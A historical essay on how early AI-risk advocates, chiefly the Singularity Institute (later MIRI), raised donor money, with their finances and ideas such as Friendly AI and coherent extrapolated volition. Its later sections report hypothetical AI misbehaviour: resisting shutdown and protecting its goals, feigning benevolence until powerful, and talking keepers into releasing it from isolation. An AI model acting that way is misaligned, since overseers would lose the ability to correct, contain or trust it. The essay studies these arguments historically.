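# Why early advocates asked donors to fund research on the long-term impact of advanced AI

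## Who first asked donors to pay for this research?

From 2000 onward, a few people in the United States and Britain asked private donors to fund research on the long-term impact of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They wanted to know how machines more capable than humans would affect the world, and how to make the outcome good. The first organisation devoted entirely to this work was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American charity that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It relied mostly on donations, many of them from people who had made money in software, and still took in less than $1 million a year in 2011. This early period of appeals ended in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a far richer grant-maker, made the safety of advanced AI one of its focus areas, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

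### The ideas a donor had to learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as humans. A chess program does not count, however well it plays, because it cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment. Donors in 2000 would have been paying for research on a machine that nobody had built.

The reason to worry about advanced AI before it exists goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a successor better than itself, which could do the same, until machines far surpassed human ability. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile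 enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Timelines Wiki). Early advocates mostly asked donors to fund work on meeting that condition. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 essay on the coming "singularity", the word from which the institute took its name.

"Friendly AI" was the institute's own term for AI whose motives are benevolent and stay benevolent as it modifies itself. The second condition is harder to meet. A program that can rewrite its own code can, in principle, also rewrite its goals, so starting with good motives doesn't guarantee that it will keep them.

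An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford, popularized the term in a 2002 paper. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe in his sense if the survivors could rebuild. The advocates considered badly designed AGI an existential risk.

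### The Singularity Institute and its donors

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, and the Atkinses supplied the first money. Yudkowsky, then twenty, had been writing about superhuman machines since 1996, and he became the institute's main researcher and best-known advocate. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the charity stated on its early tax returns that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it dropped that wording in 2007.

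American donors could not be sure of a tax deduction until the following spring. On 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list that the institute was now a public charity and accepted donations by cheque and PayPal. The list was a meeting place for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities, and much of the institute's early support came from their circle. In a longer version of the notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute planned to eventually design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own design, which was meant to grow into the first AI beyond the human level.

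For several years the institute had little to spend. The best guide to this period is *SIAI: An Examination* (2011), in which a reader of the blog LessWrong, who had no tie to the institute, went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 before deciding whether to give. From 2002 to 2004 the institute filed the short return available to small charities. The grants it paid in those years went to Yudkowsky for his AI research. Because he was also an officer of the charity, the returns noted that no public funds paid for these grants. The Atkinses probably provided the money.

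The institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in 2004 and moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which put it closer to the technology industry's money. Peter Thiel, the co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal, became its most important backer. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, he led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000, which Timelines Wiki describes as successful. He joined the institute's board of advisers before the challenge closed. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference on science, technology and the future, later in 2006.

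Matching became the institute's standard way to raise money. A wealthy donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a ceiling, so small donors feel that their gifts count twice. They do only if the wealthy donor would otherwise have kept the money, which is hard to know from outside. A much bigger challenge, of $400,000, followed in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described it as backed by Thiel. The life-extension blog Fight Aging! reprinted the institute's own appeal in *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*. The appeal began with the prediction that humanity would probably create a powerful AI "in the coming decades".

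The 2007 tax return shows more clearly who paid. Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000, which *SIAI: An Examination* describes as the bulk of that year's public support. Its author had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts and was surprised to find the reverse. Someone thinking of giving $100 could see the gift as negligible beside Thiel's, or as useful because the charity could lose most of its income if two or three people lost interest and so had good reason to want a few hundred more supporters.

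Smaller donors also gave. A challenge that matched gifts up to $100,000 reached its goal in 2010, and $78,455 of that sum went into the institute's general fund, according to the running total in the LessWrong post *The last days of the singularity challenge*. Late that year, Thiel also invited wealthy Silicon Valley people to an event for eight unusual causes, including the institute, and promised to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* put the attendance at roughly 200, so Thiel's match could give any one group at most about $200,000.

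For the next challenge, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, offered to match gifts up to $125,000 until 20 January 2011. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, wrote the appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), for people interested in "optimal philanthropy", by which he meant getting the most expected benefit to humanity from each dollar. In a statement for the appeal, Tallinn wrote that humans had run the planet because they were its most intelligent species, that machines would take over that position this century, and that there would be only one chance to get the transition right.

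Some donors described their gifts in replies on LessWrong. One reader gave $2,700, his entire bank balance, and later another $850. Another wrote a cheque for $13,200. A student gave $100, and a donor in India gave $500 and said it hurt in rupees. Early in the drive, one commenter estimated that gifts announced in the thread came to about $6,700, when the public counter stood at $8,500. If the estimate was right, readers of a single blog, which Yudkowsky had started in 2009, were then supplying most of the money from small donors.

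### What the money paid for

By June 2010, several people had asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, what a gift to the institute was worth, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, took up the question in person in February 2011, when he interviewed several of the institute's staff and went through the budget with them. More than a year later, he publicly declined to recommend the institute.

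The institute was small, and Karnofsky noted expenses of around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Michael Vassar, the president, $60,000, and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, $50,000. Anna Salamon, a researcher who had presented a back-of-the-envelope calculation of the value of thinking about these questions at the 2009 Summit, earned $36,000. The institute also housed and fed visiting fellows, paid some of them $1,500 a month, and spent about $15,000 a month on the whole fellows programme. The salaries suggest that the staff were not there for the money, and *SIAI: An Examination* suggests that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a commercial programmer.

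Staff estimated the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Both sides treated these figures as rough, and the income estimate turned out to be low. The institute's 2010 tax return, in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists revenue of $914,898 and expenses of $644,669. Programmes, chiefly the Summit, brought in $158,891 of that revenue, but gifts alone exceeded the staff estimate, at $756,002. If Thiel's $250,000 fell within the same year, he supplied about a third of the gifts. In 2011 spending rose to $955,744, slightly more than the institute took in, while gifts fell to $664,211.

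When Karnofsky called, the institute's staff told him they had no immediate plans for more funding, beyond a small surplus to hire good people when they met them. They were still laying the theoretical groundwork for a Friendly AI. If they ever had that and the right team to build one, they said, the project could cost several million dollars a year.

A careful donor would also have found a theft in the accounts. In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled money. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of its 2009 gross receipts of $631,794. It pressed criminal charges and, according to Timelines Wiki, eventually recovered part of the money. Readers of *SIAI: An Examination* argued about the theft. One found it embarrassing that a group devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect its own bank account. Another reported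 that board members could now watch the accounts online and reviewed transactions every month. The criticism seems fair to me as a point about management in 2009, but it has little bearing on whether AGI is dangerous.

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Timelines Wiki credits him with making the organisation more professional and improving its dealings with donors. Tallinn, Evans and Thiel's foundation were early backers who stayed for a long time, and each gave at least $500,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

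### Oxford, and the view from the field

Tallinn explained his gift partly by saying that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the challenge as seriously. One candidate in Europe was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom had founded it in 2005 as part of the James Martin 21st Century School, with initial funding from the school's benefactor, James Martin, a British author and computing entrepreneur. AI was only part of its work, as its researchers also studied other existential risks, human enhancement and the ethics of new technology. Unlike the Singularity Institute in California, it had a university's name and a large initial benefactor, and it depended much less on appeals to blog readers.

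Most AI researchers did not take the premise seriously. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and reported that summer. Overall, they were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. Some wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But they agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for avoiding surprises.

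A donor could read the panel's views either way. The panel was a selected group of senior people, not a poll of the field, but its members knew the technology, and they rejected the step in the argument that made the matter urgent. But they also saw a use for research similar to some of what the advocates wanted. Karnofsky met the same attitude two years later. He told the institute's staff that the well-known people who ought to be able to judge its arguments mostly seemed to ignore them. In reply, the staff named Thiel, an investor, and Tallinn, a programmer. They could also have mentioned the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, which was the first edition to discuss Yudkowsky and Friendly AI.

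## What good outcome was the money meant to secure?

The institute's answer changed during its first decade. At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky wanted donors to help bring about superhuman AI as early as possible. By 2004 he believed that such an AI would probably kill everyone unless its builders first solved a hard design problem, and he wanted donors to fund work on it. By 2011 the institute's plans combined this research with a conference, recruitment and books on clear thinking.

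### The plan to hurry

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed founding the institute and explained what it would do. Yudkowsky sent the plan to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before the institute existed. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence smarter than humans, which he wanted to achieve by building a seed AI. His target date was 2010, but he preferred 2005.

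He was in a hurry because he thought a war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, could exterminate humanity. He guessed that AI would arrive around 2020 at the current pace, while nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010. By these estimates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before the AI he expected to prevent catastrophe, and donors would be paying to close that gap.

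The work would begin with a programming language, Flare, and a set of free AI tools, Aicore, that would make ordinary software cheaper to write. Yudkowsky hoped that an industry would grow around the tools, as one had around the free operating system Linux, and that businesses and volunteers would do much of the development. The institute would then use the results to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

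In his section on funding, grants and donations, he named two likely sources of early money: private foundations and wealthy individuals, who were mostly in Silicon Valley. Foundations usually tie a grant to a particular project, so their money might go to the projects they liked best rather than the most important ones. If no foundation would fund general AI work, he was prepared, as a last resort, to offer them a program that taught children mathematics. Individuals could fund anything, but they were harder to find because they published no criteria. His main strategy was therefore to find at least one donor rich enough that the institute could stop worrying about money.

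He wanted small gifts to be easy to make but didn't count on them, since even charities that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. According to its 2007 tax return, the institute also got most of its public support from three people.

He also estimated what different amounts would buy, though he warned that he might have even the order of magnitude wrong:

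| Money available | What Yudkowsky expected it to buy |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | A legal shell that could accept gifts and apply for grants |
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two software projects, with at least two full-time programmers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, paid writers, conventions and perhaps a minimal seed AI project |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The full seed AI, possibly in time to beat nanotechnology |

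To begin, he wanted about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could last at least three years.

The plan that donors could read in 2000 also described a nightmare scenario in which the seed AI is almost ready and the board of directors, made up of funders who once thought the idea sounded cool, loses its nerve. Board members start interfering with the design and demand something like the fixed laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his fiction. To protect the designers from such interference, Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to be free to leave with the code. He also wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries, partly because this would make it easier for the engineers to start again elsewhere.

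### From hastening AI to making it safe

Within the year, in September 2000, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. The institute did start developing Flare in July 2001 but cancelled the project in 2003, according to Timelines Wiki. Besides these changes of method, Yudkowsky also changed his mind in the same years about what a superhuman AI would do.

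In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he had made a huge philosophical mistake about how morality works, which led him to think that he could get a Friendly AI simply by building a powerful self-improving system and letting it go. He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty, between September 1999 and September 2000. Timelines Wiki dates his change of view to 2000 to 2003 and describes its core as the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The two accounts are consistent if he saw the problem at twenty and spent the next few years working out how bad it was. The institute's stated purpose already included the word "Friendly" when it opened in July 2000.

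His examples from 2004 show why he had come to expect AI to be dangerous by default. In one, programmers who want to make people happy train an AI to make humans smile. The AI learns only to produce smiles, and if it were powerful enough, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In another, an AI that works for presses of a "reward button" might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. Neither AI would have to hate people to harm them, because people would be in the way of what its training had rewarded.

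Yudkowsky also thought that careless builders had the easier job, because a programmer could wipe out humanity with any method of self-improvement that worked, even without understanding why it worked. Faster computers would help with that trial and error, but he believed they would not help at all with making an AI Friendly. If he was right, speeding up AI in general was harmful, and a donor who had liked the plan of 2000 should have wanted nearly the opposite. The argument rested on thought experiments, since nobody had a self-improving AI to test.

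The purpose the institute gave on its tax returns changed more slowly. In 2007, according to Timelines Wiki, it replaced the original aim of creating a Friendly AI with developing a "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and fostering a community of researchers. From 2010 its stated aims were to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. In 2013, under its new name, it aimed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence would have a positive impact, and to build one itself only "as necessary". Between 2001 and 2013, donors went from supporting a project to build the first superhuman AI to mainly supporting research that other builders might use.

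### What a Friendly AI would have to do

In 2010 the institute briefly explained its goal to outsiders in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). The paper argued that designers might be able to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, given what it knew, even though they couldn't guarantee the results. For example, nobody could inspect Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, and conclude that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones.

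The guarantee would have to hold while the AI rewrote itself, perhaps through a million successive changes to its code. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals would survive all million changes would be only about 37%. Ordinary software testing would not be good enough, so the institute wanted something closer to mathematical proof. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees might be possible because a computer chip carries out its instructions with almost perfect predictability.

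Early advocates also gave a reason to expect an AI's goals to last. Gandhi does not want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to, he would refuse it, because he can see that taking it would lead to killing, which he now opposes. Most AIs can be expected to protect their goals for the same reason, provided that they can correctly predict the effects of changing their own code. Designers should therefore look for a way to build an AI that wants to be Friendly in the first place, rather than give it arbitrary goals and add a conscience to restrain it, since the AI would want to remove the conscience.

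The same reasoning makes mistakes hard to repair. When Yudkowsky first took up the problem, he noticed that an AI built to maximise a fixed goal won't let anyone change that goal, even to replace a bad one with a good one. He therefore looked for a design that would accept correction and keep accepting it after modifying itself.

The hardest part to explain to a donor was probably why programmers could not simply write down some good goals. Yudkowsky explained this with a utility function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is. In his example, what people care about is a sum, U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, with 245 terms, one for each human drive. A programmer who writes ten moral principles into an AI has only approximated ten of those terms. The AI will give no weight to the other 235, so if liberty is one of them, it may lock everyone up to keep them safe. The number 245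 is only an illustration, but Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, surveyed moral psychology, neuroeconomics and research on motivation and also concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore suggested that the AI should learn human values by watching people, asking them questions or even scanning their brains. It should not treat those values as final, because moral views change and sometimes improve. An AI that had permanently adopted the common values of 1800 might now be trying to bring back slavery.

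### Good for whom?

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI learn its values from everyone alive, then about six billion people, with the programmers counting for no more than anyone else. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions, rather than simply do what they asked, and act where those wishes agreed. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

The idea depends on a difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. To "extrapolate" a volition is to work out such a choice.

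The AI would first correct a model of each person's mind in four ways:

1. It would supply facts that the person lacked, such as where the diamond was.
2. It would let the person think for longer and more clearly, which might reveal a simpler way to get what they wanted.
3. It would take account of the sort of person they wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who hates nobody, the wish to kill drops out.
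4. It would let the modelled people influence one another as they matured, because nobody's views develop in isolation.

The AI would then look for agreement among people's wishes. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. Within days of writing these weighting rules, Yudkowsky decided they might belong to a later stage, because too much compromise at the start could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first design.

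Finally, the AI would find out what humanity wanted to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution or something nobody had thought of. The programmers would therefore need only a satisfactory starting point, because humanity could correct their mistakes. This was also why Yudkowsky did not begin by giving each person a separate wish. People could still choose separate wishes after starting with a collective decision, but he saw no way to return to a collective decision after starting with separate wishes.

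Yudkowsky argued for including everybody with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superhuman AI and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. An outsider would advise them to consult all of humanity rather than build in their own creed. Yudkowsky thought he should follow the advice he would give them. This is a good argument against letting programmers impose their values, but it doesn't show that consulting everyone would produce a good result.

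The main difficulty is that people's wishes might not agree, even after all the corrections. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of two main problems, along with how to program such a thing at all. Yudkowsky described a bad case in which 80% of people remain selfish and only 20% care about fairness. The majority might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since those beings would have had no vote. It might also exclude the other 20% from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility".

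Christian Rovner, who became the institute's volunteer coordinator in 2002, was uncomfortable with the idea that a majority could vote away basic rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. The most he could offer was a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not alter its decisions.

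The reply addresses the concern about arrogant programmers better than the concern about bad majorities. Yudkowsky suspected that most people wish to be better than they are, but he admitted this was an intuition and called it "worthless reasoning". An off switch would spare humanity a bad result from this AI, but it would not stop anyone else from building a worse one, which was the danger the institute had asked donors to help avert.

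He did not want supporters to spend their time on this question, because he thought the technical work was harder and more urgent. On SL4, a mailing list about the far future, he began to charge people who wanted to argue about what kind of world the AI would create. They had to donate $10 to the institute for 48 hours of argument, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity. He also warned that he might scrap the idea of extrapolated volition in 2005, but Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still presented it as a solution to the problem of what goals to give a highly intelligent machine.

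### What the institute proposed to buy

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to start four research programmes, which they chose because the benefits of early work would compound over time:

- **Friendly AI theory.** Computer scientists would study programs that modify themselves and keep stable goals. They could start from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that makes provably optimal improvements to itself under certain assumptions.
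- **Stable brain emulations.** Neuroscientists would look into copying the brain of a person with known motives into a computer, which might be a safer route to superhuman intelligence. Other researchers would ask how law and society could keep competition among such copies from turning dangerous.
- **Models of AI risk.** Researchers would use economics, game theory, computer security and evolutionary analysis to study how AI might grow and what could go wrong.
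- **Better institutions.** Researchers would look for ways to improve forecasting, correct common errors in thinking about catastrophes, and help countries avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

All four items on the list were research, and only the first depended on the institute's theory of Friendly AI, which made the list more attractive to a cautious donor. Karnofsky would argue in 2012 that Friendly AI was the wrong target, but someone who agreed with him could still have wanted better models of the risk. The institute admitted that it was too small to do all this work and hoped to get others started on it.

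The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) was more mixed. Research was one of its four priorities for 2011 and 2012, alongside the Singularity Summit, better management, and a combination of outreach, education and fundraising. If income stayed level, the institute would invite four to eight more research associates, redesign its website, expand its volunteer programme and keep the Summit growing. Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI research, the central problem that a donor might have assumed he was already working on.

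The institute argued that these activities served the research. The Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and was beginning to make a profit. LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and its community had been a "critical source of funding and talent". Yudkowsky's books might reach the technical researchers that the institute needed. Donors could check the case for the Summit fairly easily, because a profitable conference does not use up donations, but they could not know in advance whether the books would bring in recruits.

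The plan also set out how the institute would spend another $500,000 a year. It would hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems, take in professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. It would also run a two-week summer programme to train and recruit young people who had done very well in mathematics and computing competitions. Most of these activities were research. The institute did not give a budget for each item, but at Yudkowsky's salary of about $80,000, the two researchers would have cost about $160,000, less than a third of the total. Six months earlier, its staff had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding.

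Some of the remaining items were ordinary good management. The institute promised to publish its tax returns and audited accounts and to expand to five independent board members. Yudkowsky had called for open finances in his 2000 plan, and the 2009 theft gave donors a more practical reason to want them.

In June 2012, three weeks after Karnofsky publicly declined to recommend the institute, Muehlhauser began publishing a series called *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. Each post described one concrete project and estimated its cost, so that donors could compare projects instead of judging the institute as a whole. The research proposals included paying for good papers, building up a Friendly AI team and studying strategy. *Strategic research on AI risk* cited Norman Rasmussen's study of nuclear power plants, which had correctly predicted several details of the later accident at Three Mile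 Island, to show what strategic research could achieve. The example is encouraging, but the comparison is generous because Rasmussen could study reactors that engineers had already designed, whereas nobody in 2012 had a design for an AGI.

Another project was outreach to highly competent scientists whose work might lead to AGI. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* proposed reaching them through conversations and introductory papers, and named three: Josh Tenenbaum, who studied human learning at MIT; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, who was trying to simulate the brain. This differed greatly from the plan of 2000, in which the institute would have built the AI itself and had little use for academic AI researchers.

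The institute soon gave up much of its other work. Its training in reasoning moved to a separate organisation, which took the name Center for Applied Rationality in May 2012. Singularity University acquired the Summit that December. According to Timelines Wiki, Muehlhauser announced in April 2013 that MIRI would do less public outreach and focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

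## Why did advocates say the outcome concerned everyone?

Whatever the Singularity Institute proposed to buy with donors' money, it told them that the result would affect every person alive. In a short talk in 2007, Yudkowsky told a small conference that the arrival of minds smarter than humans was "probably the single most important issue in the world". He and other advocates made the case for this in pieces over several years. Put together, it has five steps:

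1. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence.
2. Machines could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. The change could happen too fast for people to correct their mistakes.
4. Most goals that such a machine might have would compete with human survival for resources, even if the machine bore humans no malice.
5. So nobody could stand aside from the result.

### Intelligence and power

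Yudkowsky counted social skills as part of intelligence because they also reside in the brain. He was replying to the many people who think of intelligence as a talent for calculus or chess and object that success in life takes more than that. He wanted his audience to think of the difference between humans and chimpanzees rather than between professors and other people. Humans came to dominate the Earth through their intelligence rather than their physical strength.

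In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Salamon explained why intelligence should bring power regardless of its owner's goals. The world is rarely arranged in the best possible way for a given goal. A more intelligent being is better at thinking of other arrangements and finding ways to reach them, so it can turn a little power into a lot. Even a program that controlled only a screen could get physical work done by persuading people to do it.

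The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that a difference in brains once mattered enormously, but it is weaker evidence about what a single brilliant mind could do, because people depend on one another. They built cities with knowledge that millions of others had accumulated over thousands of years, while human brains stayed much the same. Salamon herself said that culture took over from evolution perhaps 100,000 years ago.

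### Machines beyond the human level

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific discovery, practical judgement and social skills. The scientific community did not qualify because nobody can hold a conversation with it, even though its members together know far more than any one person.

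The main reason to think smarter-than-human intelligence is possible comes from evolution. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent species that could. If civilisation began as soon as brains were good enough to build it, those brains are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence.

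This argument is persuasive about what could exist, but it doesn't show when it might. Bostrom claimed only that there was no good reason to dismiss the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. Many prominent AI researchers remained unconvinced, and according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), one reason was that AI systems could still barely guide robots to open doors. That was a fair comment on the machines of 2015, but it is weak evidence of what later ones might do.

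### Why the change might be fast

Bostrom thought that getting from the AI of 2003 to the human level would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the last stage might take days rather than years. Yudkowsky compared the process to balancing a pen on its end, because a pen that tilts even slightly falls the rest of the way.

Digital minds would also have advantages over people. Whoever built one could copy it, and Salamon said there could be billions of copies if it ran on an ordinary computer. Programmers could edit one and test the result within minutes, whereas raising a person takes about 20 years. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected plenty of computers to be available, because hardware was improving steadily while AI researchers were still looking for the right software.

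They also admitted that researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, which would slow the process. Whether there is an explosion depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose an AI's first redesign of itself adds 10 points to its ability on some scale. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each later redesign adds 20% more than the one before, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and their total grows without limit.

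Nobody knew which pattern was closer to the truth. In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called these returns the key issue and agreed that there had been very little attempt to treat Good's idea formally. By then the institute had been asking for donations for more than a decade, yet the step in its argument that made the case urgent still had a large gap.

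Even an AI that thinks very fast might have to wait for experiments and other physical processes. Yudkowsky's 2007 story allows no time for an experiment to fail. In it, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes the protein, and has advanced nanotechnology a few days after the parcel arrives.

### Why a machine without malice might be deadly

Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems in California, argued that such behaviour didn't depend on a peculiar goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he wrote that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that would be present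 unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

His example, recorded in the transcript Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, was a robot that wants only to play good chess:

- It will try to improve its own software, because a better program will help it in every future game.
- It will protect its goal, because a future version that wanted something else would play less chess.
- It will resist being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess at all.
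- It will try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal tells it to care whom it hurts.

Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics that an agent must act as if it were maximising a single utility function or risk wasting resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A self-improving AI could look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. The theorem explains why the AI's behaviour might become more consistent, but the danger still depends on its goals.

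*But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky and colleagues also said that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough not to need to.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, rejected the chess example. It argued that a chess program only searches through board positions and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so no amount of computing power would make it defend its plug. This is true of Deep Blue, but Omohundro was describing a robot that can predict the effects of its actions in the world, and such a machine could represent its own off switch. A later dispute between Karnofsky and the institute was partly about how far designers could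 avoid building that kind of machine.

Salamon considered several reasons why a superintelligence might spare people anyway. It might trade with humans, but it could probably design better trading partners. It might ignore them, as humans ignore ants, but humans have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. It might value human culture, but it would have no more reason to share human tastes than a dung beetle does.

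These replies work if an AI's goals are roughly a random draw from all possible goals. But engineers do not choose goals at random, and they can test a system before relying on it. Omohundro's argument therefore supports the claim that careless design would be dangerous. To conclude that disaster is likely, a donor also had to believe that careful design is very difficult. Yudkowsky argued for this separately, based on the complexity of human values.

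### Why nobody could stand aside

If these arguments are right, the goals of one machine might decide what happens to everyone. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal. Locking it in an isolated computer might not help, because it could persuade its keepers to let it out. Yudkowsky added that a mind able to rewrite itself would tend to keep its original goals, so the first such mind might determine the whole future of intelligence that began on Earth. A farmer who had never used a computer would have as much at stake as the programmers, even without counting future generations.

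The argument implies that the stakes are very high, but not necessarily that disaster is likely. In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, reproduced in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), Bostrom described risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person and how probable they are. Human extinction is the worst case on the first two measures, whether its probability is one in two or one in a million.

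### The promised benefits

For much of its first decade, the institute appealed to hope at least as openly as to fear. In 2004, its website described it as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", as Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, noted. Its essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity?* argued that nobody could say how much good a superintelligence might do, just as Benjamin Franklin could not have predicted computers from his experiments with electricity, but that it was possible to set a minimum. If people could see how more or faster human-style thinking would solve a problem, a smarter mind could probably solve it too, perhaps by a method nobody had imagined.

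On this view, superintelligence could end disease, poverty and involuntary death. Yudkowsky made the same case at Stanford in May 2006, in a talk called "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". According to the announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, he would address how to shape the explosion "for the benefit of humanity".

Bostrom listed more benefits. He thought a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. It could stop and reverse ageing, or let people move their minds into computers. It could also make people more intelligent, enrich their emotional lives and give them more time for play and for one another.

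He wanted at least all humans, and probably many animals, to receive a significant share of these benefits. He argued that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so people need not haggle much over exactly how to divide them. He warned that the builders might make the machine serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. A donor who hoped to see poverty end therefore had to care about who controlled the machine as well as whether it worked.

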